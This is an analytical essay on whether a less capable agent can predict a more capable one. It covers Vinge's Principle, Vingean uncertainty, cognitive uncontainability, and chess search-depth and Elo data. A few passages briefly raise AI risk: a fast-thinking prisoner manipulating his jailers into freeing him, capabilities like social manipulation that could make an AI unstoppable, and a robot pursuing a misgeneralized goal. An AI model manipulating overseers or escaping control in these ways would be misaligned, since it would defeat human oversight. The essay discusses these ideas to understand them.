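# Whether a Less Capable Agent Can Model a Far More Capable One

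## What it means to model another agent, and what a capability gap is

An agent often has to form expectations about another agent that thinks much better than it does. How far it can do so is a question for game theory, logic and the philosophy of mind, and the modern discussion goes back to a rejected short story. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, had in mind an obvious sequel to his early story "Bookworm, Run!", about the first human being with amplified intelligence. He never wrote it, but he sent something similar to the magazine editor John Campbell, whose reply began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, and the online reference entry *Vinge law* reprints it. He concluded that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage,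 or show them as children or in disguise. In an interview with Strange Horizons, he added a workaround of his own, a disaster large enough to knock technology back to a level that an author can describe.

A novelist has to write what a character says and does, line by line, and doing that properly for a far better mind would require that mind's ideas. Vinge (1993) extended this point from fiction to forecasting in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, arguing that greater-than-human intelligence would force people to discard their existing models of the future. Five years later, in a mailing-list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), he claimed only that superhuman progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances, and he cheerfully speculated about it. That weaker claim allows for partial understanding. Campbell's letter was about writing out a superior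 mind's thoughts, and a reader who could never do that might still guess what the character wants, or that she will get it.

### Agents and models

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions based on it. *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about making advanced AI safe, describes the standard case as a loop of observing, learning, modeling the consequences, acting, and observing the results. People and some programs do all of this. A thermostat does only part of it, since it reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off but doesn't learn.

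A model of an agent is anything that lets another agent form justified expectations about its actions, their outcomes or its properties, so lucky guesses don't count. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of work in computer science, defines a model more narrowly, in a way that suits programming, as a function that takes some part of the observed history of interaction and returns a prediction. The prediction may concern the other agent's next action, its goals and plans, or the class of behaviour it belongs to, such as "aggressive". The wider definition also covers knowledge from outside that history, such as the other agent's source code.

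A very crude model can still work. In an exchange with colleagues, Hal Finney pointed out that a butterfly, which presumably understands nothing, has an instinct to keep away from large animals. That instinct amounts to a model of human beings, and it is accurate enough for the butterfly's purposes. But a good model of quite a simple agent can be hard to get, even for a vastly more sophisticated observer. Suppose an observer takes another agent to be a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of internal states that moves between them as inputs arrive. Albrecht and Stone note that learning the automaton from its behaviour is NP-complete, which means that in the worst case every known method takes time that grows very rapidly with the automaton's size.

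### What a model can deliver

The most demanding prediction a model can make is an agent's exact next action. A barista makes this kind of prediction when starting a regular customer's double espresso as the customer opens the door. Albrecht and Stone write P(a | H) for the probability that an agent takes action a after a history H, and they call the agent's choices deterministic if every history has some action with probability 1. An agent that tosses coins or makes mistakes can't be predicted exactly, even if it isn't clever.

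A model that cannot predict an agent's exact action may still give a probability distribution over its actions. A goalkeeper who has watched a striker take ten penalties, six to the left, three to the right and one down the middle, can assign those directions probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent for the next one. The goalkeeper is treating the frequencies of past play as the striker's strategy, a rule game theorists call fictitious play. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, but allows that better-than-random statistics about it remain possible. Such statistics vary a lot in usefulness. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can make a useless but perfectly calibrated forecast by giving each of twenty legal moves a 5 per cent chance, because exactly one of the twenty will be played.

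Someone can know the outcome without having either of these. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines being in an unfamiliar city, where a friend drives him to the airport. He has no idea whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, but he is confident before the drive starts that it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and took different turns. His confidence rests on a few abstract facts: the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city.

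One reader of the essay objected that anyone can predict that a pinball will end up in the hole without predicting its bounces, and that this doesn't show gravity is intelligent. Another reader's reply seems right. The odds for each bounce are enough to work out that the ball will reach the bottom. To work out that Garry Kasparov, then the usual example of a supreme chess player, will win a game, one has to know that he is trying to win and is good at it, because a weak player's odds for each of his moves don't imply that he will.

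A goal is different again, because an agent can have one and fail to achieve it. If a man walks along a row of parked cars, pressing a key fob and looking up after each press, a passer-by can tell that he is trying to find his car without knowing whether he is in the right car park. An agent's competence doesn't reveal its goal either. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that two minds that are extremely good at predicting the world will tend to agree, since there is only one world to be right about, but two minds that are extremely good at steering it may well steer it toward different outcomes.

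Finally, a model may be used to prove that a system has a certain property. An engineer with the wiring diagram of a lift can show that the motor gets no current while the doors are open, and therefore that the lift never moves with open doors, whichever buttons the passengers press and in whatever order. The proof applies to the real lift only as far as the diagram is accurate, and it doesn't predict which floor the lift will visit next.

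### Simulation and abstract reasoning

A model of an agent can be used to form expectations about it through simulation or abstract reasoning. Simulation means running the agent's decision process, or a copy of it, step by step and reading off the result, as an astronomer computes the planets' future positions from their present ones. Abstract reasoning means deriving facts about the agent from its goal, design or code without running it. Yudkowsky's essay gives a toy example in which a coin starts heads up and turns over once a minute. We can work out that it will show heads after a hundred minutes without picturing every turn. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* gives a fuller example. The programmers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, did not know what moves it would make against Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, and from this they could justifiably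 conclude that it was trying to win.

Simulating another agent, where it is possible, gives the agent's exact action but takes computing time. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asked whether a person could predict every Deep Blue move by carrying out all of its computations on paper. In principle a person could, but if a program examines a million positions a second and a person who never sleeps manages one a minute, each second of the program's computation takes the person nearly two years. A simulator also needs the program itself and its inputs, and nobody has the equivalent for a human opponent.

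### The kinds of capability gap

A capability gap is a difference between agents in computing power, search, knowledge, or depth of reasoning about others. Each kind of gap has different consequences.

Computing power is the number of steps an agent can carry out in a given time, together with the memory to hold the results. Vinge called a mind that is like a human one but faster "weak superhumanity". He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, and so has years of subjective time to devise "helpful advice" that happens to set him free. "Strong superhumanity" involves more than speed. Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever produce a human insight. *Vinge law* reports the writer Larry Niven's observation that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months,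 so fast minds are easier to depict than deep ones. If speed is the only difference, the weaker agent eventually reaches the same conclusions, but extra time apparently would not give the dog a human insight.

Search is the exploration of possible courses of action. Agents differ in how many they consider, how far ahead they follow them and how soon they drop the bad ones. Two chess programs can differ greatly in this even on identical computers. Better search helps only when there are better strategies left to find. Noughts and crosses is small enough that anyone can learn to play it perfectly, so better search gives no advantage there. Arbital calls a problem "rich" if extra computing power keeps yielding improvements.

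Knowledge is the set of facts and rules that an agent reasons from. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century looking at the blueprint for a 21st-century air conditioner. They might well fail to recognise it as a way of cooling a room, even after being told that it was one, because they do not know the physics that makes it work. More search would not obviously help, since they would be searching with the wrong rules.

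Depth of reasoning about others is the number of nested steps of "I think that you think" that an agent can carry out. A boy playing hide-and-seek avoids the wardrobe because his sister always looks there first. If she realises he is doing this, she leaves the wardrobe until last, and if he anticipates that, he hides there after all. One child may manage three such steps and another only two, even though both know the house equally well.

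An agent can be ahead in one of these respects and behind in another. Suppose a route-planning program has a complete street map but no local news. It compares thousands of routes and on most days finds a quicker one than a taxi driver with thirty years' experience would have thought of. On market days, the driver takes an unpromising side street because she knows that stalls block the road to the bridge, which the program's map doesn't show. Suppose that, out of ten, the program scores 9 for search and 3 for knowledge, while the driver scores 4 for search and 8 for knowledge. If "at least as capable" means scoring at least as high in every respect, neither is at least as capable as the other. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering partial because it can leave some pairs unranked. One could force a ranking by adding up the scores, but with equal weights these two tie at 12. Slightly more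 weight on either search or knowledge would break the tie, and the right weights depend on whether it is market day.

Arbital makes the same point with a bee, which can build a hive, and a beaver, which can build a dam. Neither can learn the other's skill by watching. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists several separate capabilities, including scientific and engineering research, rapid self-replication and social manipulation, any one of which might make an AI system impossible for humans to stop. The paper compares this to a virus, which can destroy its host without being more intelligent than the host in any natural sense, because it only has to get past the immune system.

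A surprising move is weak evidence that the agent making it is more capable. Yampolskiy quotes an observation from Arbital that an AI could be less competent than a human overall and still have strategies that humans fail to foresee, because it searches a part of the space of options that humans handle badly. Anyone who calls an agent "weaker" or "stronger" needs to specify a domain, such as chess or driving across a particular city, and say what the gap consists of.

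### Three separate questions

Even when the domain and the gap are fixed, three questions can still be confused. One is whether the weaker agent can model the stronger, which was Campbell's question. For exact actions, the usual answer is Vinge's Principle, which holds that in a rich enough domain an agent cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do. The principle does not rule out predicting the outcome, which the airport passenger knows without being able to predict a single turn.

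A stronger agent cannot necessarily model a weaker one completely. A complete model has to cover everything the weaker agent will do, including how it reacts to being predicted, and the stronger agent has to produce it with little enough computation to be able to use it. Theorists call this relation containment. An agent that is better at chess, or faster, does not obviously contain the weaker one in this sense.

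The remaining question is whether two agents can model each other, which arises with or without a capability gap. Albrecht and Stone distinguish agents whose behaviour is fixed from agents that adapt, such as one that learns models of other agents and bases its decisions on them. When two agents that do this meet, each one's action depends on what it expects the other to do, so an exact prediction of either must account for the other's prediction of it.

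## Why predicting a better player's moves would make you as good

If you could always predict Deep Blue's moves, you could play chess as well as it does by making the move you predict in each position. You don't play that well, so you evidently can't always predict its moves. Arbital bases Vinge's Principle on this argument, and Yampolskiy turns it into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. A person who could accurately predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

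The full argument has more premises than these short versions mention:

1. In every position, you can predict the move that the stronger player would make there.
2. You have the prediction before you have to move.
3. You are able to make the predicted move yourself.
4. Anyone who makes the same move as the stronger player in every position plays as well as the stronger player.
5. So you can play as well as the stronger player.

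By assumption, the stronger player plays better than you can. So conclusion 5 is false, and at least one of the premises must be false. Premise 4 is hard to deny. If you have enough time and can make the moves, that leaves premise 1 as the false one.

Premise 1 needs the words "every position". Anyone can predict that a strong player will recapture in a queen exchange, and a club player who knows a standard opening may predict the first eight or ten moves. This doesn't make the club player a master, because copying helps only while the predictions are right. Under the principle, a weaker player can predict many moves correctly, but the predictions must fail often enough to account for the difference in strength.

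Predicting a player also takes more than being as good as that player. Two equally good grandmasters may choose different moves in the same position, and to predict a player exactly, you would have to predict the bad moves as well as the good ones. So the argument gives no reason to think that becoming as good as Deep Blue would let you predict it.

### Where the argument applies

The argument assumes that someone can play better than you can, and in some domains nobody can. An online explainer, *What is Vinge's principle?*, calls a domain rich relative to a given level of intelligence if perfect decisions are impossible at that level. Noughts and crosses is rich for a small child but not for an adult who has learned the basic strategies. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that even a perfect player can only draw against that adult. You might still fail to predict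 which corner a perfect player will start in, since all four are equally good, but that doesn't make you a worse player.

Yudkowsky adds that every game takes place in the real world, which is much more complicated than the game. If a machine could turn some of its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch you, it would have options outside the game. Knowing perfect play therefore protects you from surprise only if the machine can do nothing except place noughts.

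The pen-and-paper objection tests premise 2. The reader who proposed carrying out Deep Blue's computations by hand concluded that Deep Blue isn't more competent than a person, only faster. A person doing this would predict every move, but without a time limit they would also play exactly as well as Deep Blue, as the argument implies. With a time limit, they would run out of time long before finishing the first move.

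So "stronger" has to mean stronger within a given time and with given tools. Arbital's version of the principle allows for this with the qualifier "without machine aid" in its claim that the programmers lose their ability to predict the moves. A programmer with a second copy of Deep Blue can easily predict the first one's moves, but is then no longer the weaker player.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook in chess, because anyone who can move the pieces can make any move a grandmaster makes. In tennis, a coach may know that the champion is about to serve wide at 200 kilometres an hour and still be unable to hit that serve. If the coach could predict every serve, the coach would be as good as the champion at choosing serves, but not at hitting them.

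An agent may also be able to copy a better one without doing so. In *More on Predicting Agents*, an online discussion, one commenter imagines that Alice favours teamwork and Bob favours independence, and that both know this. Each can predict what the other will do, but neither copies the other because each thinks their own way works better. This seems to me an exception to the loose form of the principle, that the weaker agent never predicts the stronger. If Alice's way is better, Bob can predict her exactly and still do worse, because he doesn't know that she is worth copying. But he could do as well as Alice, which is the numbered argument's only conclusion.

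### The same moves, a different result

As a chess program gets stronger, you become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives this combination its name and explains it with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every move it might make. RandomBlue, in the same position, picks its move at random, using your probabilities.

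Your forecast of the next move is now the same for both opponents. If you give Deep Blue a 30 per cent chance of capturing a pawn, you give RandomBlue the same chance. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue relies entirely on your knowledge of chess and uses it less well than you do. You would always play the move you thought best, while RandomBlue sometimes picks at random a move to which you gave a 2 per cent chance because it looked like a blunder.

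You can assign the same probabilities to two players' moves and still expect one to win and the other to lose. Suppose a position has two possible moves, exactly one of which wins. You can't tell which, so you reasonably give each a probability of 0.5, but you can also reasonably be 99 per cent sure that the strong program will play the winning one. RandomBlue will play it only half the time. Over ten such positions in a row, RandomBlue will play all ten winning moves about once in a thousand attempts (0.5 to the tenth power), while the program will do so about 90 per cent of the time (0.99 to the tenth power).

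You don't know which move wins, even though that follows from the rules of chess. A reasoner who had worked out every consequence of its beliefs, which philosophers call logically omniscient, would know. It would give the winning move a probability of 0.99, and a RandomBlue built from its forecasts would win as often as Deep Blue does. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it. Anyone who calculated this for every possible game, and added up the probabilities of the games Deep Blue wins, would have to give Deep Blue and RandomBlue the same chance of winning.

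Strictly speaking, then, your opinions about the moves and about the result are inconsistent. You can't fix this, because you don't know which moves' probabilities to raise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes the ideal case, in which a logically omniscient reasoner who knows that an agent will act rationally also knows which optimal policy it will follow, and so can predict its actions. Vingean uncertainty therefore arises only for limited reasoners.

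### What to infer from a surprising move

You also learn different things from the two opponents' moves. Suppose three moves are available, A, B and C, and you estimate that they give the player who makes them winning chances of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40. To keep the comparison to a single move, assume the same strong player takes over after either opponent's move.

Your winning chances are averages over possibilities that you can't tell apart. Suppose you are certain about A, a little unsure about B, and aware that C, which looks like a plain mistake, has a small chance of being a brilliant sacrifice. The strong program can tell what each move is really worth and plays the best one. That gives you the following forecast, if your doubts about B and C are independent:

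| Move | Your estimate | What it may really be worth | Chance that the program plays it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 72% |
| B | 0.55 | 0.75 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0.50 | 18% |
| C | 0.40 | 0.94 with probability 0.1, otherwise 0.34 | 10% |

Before the program moves, you put its winning chance at about 0.66, the average of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.94 weighted by the last column. Then it plays C. It would play C only if it rated C above both A and B, which in this example happens only when the sacrifice works, so your estimate should rise to 0.94.

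RandomBlue also plays C 10 per cent of the time. When it does, you learn the result of the random draw but nothing about how good C is, so you still estimate RandomBlue's chance of winning after C at 0.40. Before the draw you put its chance at about 0.57, so the surprising move is good news for you.

Arbital claims that whenever Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect the rest of the game to go worse for you than you had expected. That is true in this example, but I don't think it is true in general, because you could have the same three estimates for different reasons. You might be certain that C, a dull retreat, is worth 0.40, but think there is a 20 per cent chance that you have overlooked a reply that punishes both A and B. If that reply exists, A and B are worth 0.20 and 0.15, and if not, 0.70 and 0.65, so their averages are still 0.60 and 0.55. The strong program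 then plays A 80 per cent of the time and C only when the reply exists. Its winning chance is 0.64 before it moves and 0.40 once it has played C, so after this unlikely move you should expect the game to go better for you than you had expected.

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* allows that either the program's move was better than you thought or the one you favoured was worse. In both versions of the example, you should conclude that C was the best of the three moves. If RandomBlue had played C, you should still think A was better.

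### Instrumental efficiency

These inferences depend on trusting the strong program to choose at least as well as you could. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as instrumentally efficient relative to you, within a domain, if its strategy always achieves at least as much of what it wants as the best strategy you can think of. If you're told that such an agent will do X, but you think Y would serve its goal better, then either the agent won't do X, Y has a flaw you've missed, or X is better than it looks.

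An efficient agent can still make mistakes, as long as you can't predict them. The same entry defines epistemic efficiency, which applies to estimates rather than strategies, and gives the example that even a superintelligence may not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. But if you could predict that its estimate would be 10 per cent too high, it could have used the same reasoning to correct the estimate.

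An agent can be efficient relative to one observer and not to another. Arbital contrasts a chess program from 1985 with one from 2015. A decent amateur might notice that the older program moves its queen more often than winning requires, and so might predict some of its errors. The same amateur can detect no such habits in the newer program, and can explain a pawn move only by saying that it probably leads to a win. Arbital did not call the chess programs of its day efficient relative to all of humanity, because a grandmaster with hours to think might still find a better move.

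Great capability does not guarantee efficiency either. A large company can do things that no individual could, yet its share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whom outsiders had considered a bad choice for years. Those outsiders could see a better strategy than the company's, so the company wasn't efficient relative to them.

The essay *Vingean Agency* describes dealing with an agent that is efficient in this way. Bob believes that Alice knows at least everything he knows and will pursue her goals at least as well as he could plan for her. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob should conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. He doesn't need to track her beliefs separately from his own, because he doesn't think she is mistaken about anything. But if Bob learns that someone has moved the cheese and Alice hasn't heard, he can infer from her left turn only where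 she thinks it is.

If you assume every odd move is clever, you will mistake a fault that makes a program give away its queen for a brilliant sacrifice until the program loses the game. Your reason for trusting the program has to come from something other than the move you are trying to explain, such as its past results or knowledge of how it searches.

### Strategies you would not have thought of

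In the example you could see all three moves, but often the weaker agent can't list the options. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when you can't hold all of its possible strategies in your mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A modern chess program is uncontainable to a novice on the board, because it may carry out plans the novice has never imagined. In the wider world the novice can easily contain it cognitively, and knows, for example, that it won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

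An agent can be uncontainable without being smarter than you. One that is less competent overall can be unpredictable because it searches among options that people handle badly. Yudkowsky suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things involve such agents. Vinge's Principle allows for this, since it implies that stronger agents are unpredictable but not that only they are. The reason is Premise 4. If you could predict the less competent agent and copied its moves, you would only play as well as it does, which you can already do.

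In strong cognitive uncontainability, the agent also knows facts that you don't, and uses them to form strategies that you wouldn't recognise as successful even if you saw them in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might not have thought of running cold river water over the floors and walls, but they would understand the idea at once. They couldn't tell from an air conditioner's blueprint that it would cool the house, because they don't know that a liquid takes up heat when it evaporates and that the vapour gives the heat back when a machine compresses it. If someone switched the machine on, they would feel the cold air and agree that it worked.

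A person who doesn't know all the rules of a domain can't easily set a limit on how well someone else might do in it. People disagree about how often we are in this position, and Yampolskiy collects arguments on both sides. We seem to know only some of the rules of human psychology, since the ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising. History gives another reason to doubt that we know all the rules, because people in the tenth century couldn't have foreseen the methods of the twentieth, and we may be no better at foreseeing those of our successors.

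However, some domains look well understood. Chemists know the rules of chemistry in enough detail that we can be confident no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations, provides weaker evidence. Their absence would be even harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible, so it counts slightly against anyone being able to travel that fast. I find the historical argument more convincing than the other three as a reason for caution about our knowledge in general, but it gives no particular reason to doubt the chemistry of lead.

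### Do intelligence and predictability trade off?

In an essay on the risks of advanced AI, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose that the more intelligent a system is, the less predictable it is. Their main argument concerns deliberation, by which they mean making up one's mind by weighing reasons. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain how its deliberation will end before going through it. If there were a relatively simple procedure for predicting with certainty whether a system's actions will be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply it to itself and know the result of its deliberation in advance. They conclude that there can be no such procedure.

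They defend the assumption as intuitively plausible but do not claim to prove it. They also make two large concessions. An outside observer who knows someone's brain in detail might predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, though only by doing more computation than the choice itself requires. And people predict their own decisions with high probability all the time, as when someone is fairly sure, without reflecting on it, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument therefore only rules out predictions that are certain and take no more computation than the choice itself.

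Even when predicting exact actions, a more capable agent is not always harder to predict. A commenter in *More on Predicting Agents* observes that a child asked for the sum of two and two may answer "green", while an adult is much more predictable. When a task has one right answer and the observer knows it, an agent becomes easier to predict as it gets better at the task. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that free will requires alternative possibilities at the level of agency, and that an agent can have these and still be predictable.

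Things without intelligence can also be unpredictable. Heninger (2023) shows that even if you knew a pinball's starting position to the width of an atom, you could predict its path accurately for only a limited number of bounces. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how surprising an agent will be from how much more intelligent it is than the observer. For single moves, that can't keep working as the gap grows, because someone who gives each of twenty legal moves a 5 per cent chance will be equally surprised every time, by about 4.3 bits (a bit is the surprise of seeing how a fair coin lands), whether the moves come from a grandmaster, a perfect player or a twenty-sided die.

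Outcomes often become easier to predict as the program gets stronger. The amateur who could sometimes predict the 1985 program's queen moves couldn't be sure who would win, because that program might lose to a moderately strong amateur. Against the 2015 program, the amateur can predict fewer moves but is almost certain of the result. *Relative Abstracted Agency* gives a more current example, in which a savvy amateur predicts the outcome of a game against Stockfish, a leading chess program. The result is predictable because the program is much stronger than its opponent. If Stockfish plays an equally strong program, the amateur has to guess both the moves and the winner.

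Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this works only if you know the goal. They imagine engineers training a robot to find a red square in a labyrinth. When it becomes good at this, the engineers suppose that it has learned to solve labyrinths. But it may have learned to prefer red floors, in which case it would paint every floor it could reach once it had red paint. We already know that a chess program is trying to win, whereas the engineers would have to predict the robot's behaviour to find out its goal. I think this is a serious difficulty for predicting outcomes, but it doesn't establish a trade-off between predictability and intelligence. The engineers would be just as wrong about a stupid robot's goal, although a clever robot would probably paint more floors.

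Knowing an agent's goal lets you predict only the part of the outcome that the agent is aiming at. The person in the eleventh century who trusts the inventor of the air conditioner can be confident that the room will get cooler, but can't foresee the electricity bill. You can also sometimes learn something from an agent's methods without knowing its goal. In an example from Arbital, we find a huge alien machine that contains metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that the pipes are made of hard metal so that they keep their shape, and that the cables are there to carry power efficiently. We might then conclude that very intelligent beings built the machine, without any idea what it was for.

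## Search depth and prediction in chess and Go

Chess programs let us measure how quickly prediction gets worse as the gap between two players grows, which Vinge's Principle doesn't specify. We can measure this because a programmer can choose exactly how many moves ahead a program looks without changing anything else.

### Looking ahead

A program that looks ahead has to assume something about its opponent's replies, and the usual method, minimax, assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. One move by one side is a ply, and the number of plies the program examines is its search depth. At the last ply, the program scores each position, in the simplest case by counting a pawn as 1, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. It then works backwards, taking the highest score when it is the program's turn and the lowest when it is the opponent's.

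Suppose White can either take a pawn with the queen or retreat a knight, and Black has two sensible replies to each. The table gives White's lead in material, first after two plies and then after two more plies of best play.

| White's move | Black's reply | Lead after two plies | Lead after four plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes pawn | Bishop shuts the queen in | +1 | −3 |
| Queen takes pawn | Rook moves to the centre | +1 | +2 |
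| Knight retreats | Black castles | 0 | 0 |
| Knight retreats | Black advances a pawn | 0 | +1 |

A player who looks two plies ahead expects to gain a pawn by capturing and nothing by retreating, so it captures. A player who looks four plies ahead retreats the knight, because Black would answer the capture with the bishop move, leaving White's queen with no safe square. White could then trade the queen for a rook, for a total of 1 + 5 − 9 = −3, or play something else and lose the queen for nothing, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8.

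If the two-ply player uses its own search to predict the four-ply player's move, it wrongly predicts that the four-ply player will take the pawn. When the four-ply player retreats instead, the two-ply player should still suspect a flaw in taking the pawn if it knows that its opponent looks further ahead.

The four-ply player has an easier job, because it can predict the capture by stopping its own search after two plies, provided both players count material the same way.

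### The price of a ply

A chess player has over 30 legal moves a turn on average, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a paper on teams that combine a strong program with a human-like one. At the commonly quoted figure of 35, a four-ply search has to cover 35⁴ positions, or about 1.5 million, and each further ply multiplies that number by 35.

Programs avoid most of this work by pruning. Suppose the program in the example has already found that the knight's retreat leaves it level. It turns to the capture, and the first reply it examines is the bishop move, which leaves it three points behind. It can now ignore Black's other replies to the capture, since one good reply is enough to make the capture worse than the retreat. If the program examines the best move first in every position, each extra ply multiplies the work by only about 6, the square root of 35. A program that is a thousand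 times faster than another can therefore search about four plies deeper, because 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 is 1,296.

*A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) puts Deep Blue's speed in 1997 at 200 million positions a second and Kasparov's at two. If they had searched in the same way, Deep Blue's speed would have let it search about ten plies deeper. It could examine 36 billion positions in three minutes, enough for 13 or 14 plies under ideal pruning. The 2002 paper *Deep Blue*, by the machine's builders Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, reports that a three-minute search reached about 12 plies on average.

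Deep Blue searched some lines, such as a series of forced replies, much further than the rest, a technique called selective extension. Programs need something like this because a fixed limit can fall in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after the queen has taken a defended pawn, the program counts the pawn and misses the recapture. Sam Sloan, who helped to start a program called Rex in 1986, describes an early remedy in a comment under *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), an essay on computer chess. Rex examined every legal move to a fixed depth and then followed only checks and captures to the end. It missed any threat that began with a quiet move beyond the fixed depth. An opponent who knew this could have predicted that kind of mistake without searching as far as Rex did.

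At two positions a second, Kasparov could look at 360 positions in three minutes, enough to search about three plies under ideal pruning. Grandmasters often calculate further than that, so they must be ignoring nearly all the legal moves. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked players to think aloud, found that grandmasters looked hardly further ahead than good amateurs but considered better moves. Differences in strength among chess players may therefore come mostly from knowledge. *Expertise Increases Planning Depth in Human Gameplay* (2023), by van Opheusden and colleagues, found that players of a simpler game, a form of four-in-a-row, did plan further ahead as they improved.

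*Computer Chess and Search* calls the result of the 1980 computer chess championship perhaps the best evidence up to that time that deeper search more than compensates for a lack of knowledge. Belle, a program with special hardware for searching, tied with Chaos, which examined only selected moves, and then won the playoff convincingly. But in the 2014 final described in *The New Chess World Champion*, Komodo beat Stockfish by 33.5 to 30.5, even though Stockfish routinely searched deeper.

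### Kasparov's reading of Deep Blue

Hsu began the project as a student at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985. He titled his slides *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, and in a footnote he corrected "nothing" to "close to nothing". But the slides include a graph of chess ratings against search depth, from 4 to 13 plies. A designer can use a relation like this to estimate how strong a machine will be.

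Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in their first match in 1996, although Deep Blue became the first program to win a game against a reigning world champion. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch 3½–2½.

Near the end of the first game of the rematch, which Kasparov won, Deep Blue made a rook move with no obvious purpose. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver recounts that Kasparov and his team searched for an explanation and concluded that the machine must have calculated, some twenty moves ahead, that the natural alternative lost. Campbell told Silver that a fault had left the program unable to choose a move, so it had picked one at random. If so, Kasparov mistook a random move for evidence of very deep search.

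In the second game, Deep Blue turned down a chance to win pawns and played a quiet move that restricted its opponent. Kasparov later resigned in a position that analysts found he could probably have drawn, and he publicly suggested that a human had intervened. Silver suggests that the random move in the first game had helped to unsettle Kasparov, which is plausible but hard to check.

### From depth to results

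Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating system. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, so the stronger player should score 1/1.32, or 0.76. With a lead of 400 points, the expected score is 1/1.1, or 0.91. A score of 0.76 doesn't have to mean 76 wins in 100 games. It could also be 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses.

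The Hungarian writer László Mérő proposed counting how many steps of about 200 rating points separate a beginner from the world champion. *The New Chess World Champion* gives 11 steps for chess, 14 for the Japanese game shogi and 25 for Go, but perhaps only one for noughts and crosses. The more steps a game has, the more its players can differ in skill. Draws limit how far a chess program's rating can rise above human ratings. If a human rated 2800 can draw one game in fifty against any opponent, no opponent's rating can exceed about 3600.

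The same essay estimates that doubling a program's speed added about 30 points in 2014, down from 50 ten years earlier. A thousandfold speed advantage is about ten doublings, so it would add 300 to 500 points and give an expected score of 85 to 95 per cent. At 30 points a doubling, one ply is worth about 77 points. In 2013 Diogo Ferreira measured the gain from searching deeper directly by having the program Houdini play at fixed depths from 6 to 20 plies, and found about 66 points a ply.

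To see how a difference in depth affects prediction, we also need to know how often a shallow search picks the same move as a deep one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) compared versions of Stockfish limited to different depths on positions from human games. The last column below is a rough estimate based on 77 points per ply.

| Depth of the weaker version | How often it picks the depth-15 version's move | Expected score of the depth-15 version against it |
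|---|---|---|
| 11 plies | 69% | 85% |
| 9 plies | 63% | 93% |
| 5 plies | 47% | 99% |

With Ferreira's 66 points, the estimated scores would be 82, 91 and 98 per cent. Either way, as the gap grows from four plies to ten, the weaker version makes about a third fewer correct predictions, while its defeat becomes almost certain. Arbital calls this pattern Vingean uncertainty.

Even the version that searched only one ply ahead chose the same move as the depth-15 version 45 per cent of the time. Many positions have one obviously good move, and finding it takes little search.

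Strong programs can often disagree with each other. The strongest tested version of Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself, agreed with the depth-15 Stockfish only 47 per cent of the time. A five-ply Stockfish agreed with it just as often. You therefore can't infer the size of a gap in ability from the number of failed predictions. The result of a game between equal programs may be easy to guess if draws are common. Only 11 of the 64 games in the 2014 final had a winner, so anyone who predicted a draw every time would have been right in 83 per cent of them.

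### How well strong programs predict people

The four-ply player could predict the two-ply player by cutting its own search short. Chess websites weaken their programs in the same way, to give people an opponent they can beat. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested whether this also makes a program choose the moves that people choose. They took 10,000 games from the website Lichess in each of nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900. They dropped the first ten plies, which players often have memorized, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock. That left about 500,000 positions in each band.

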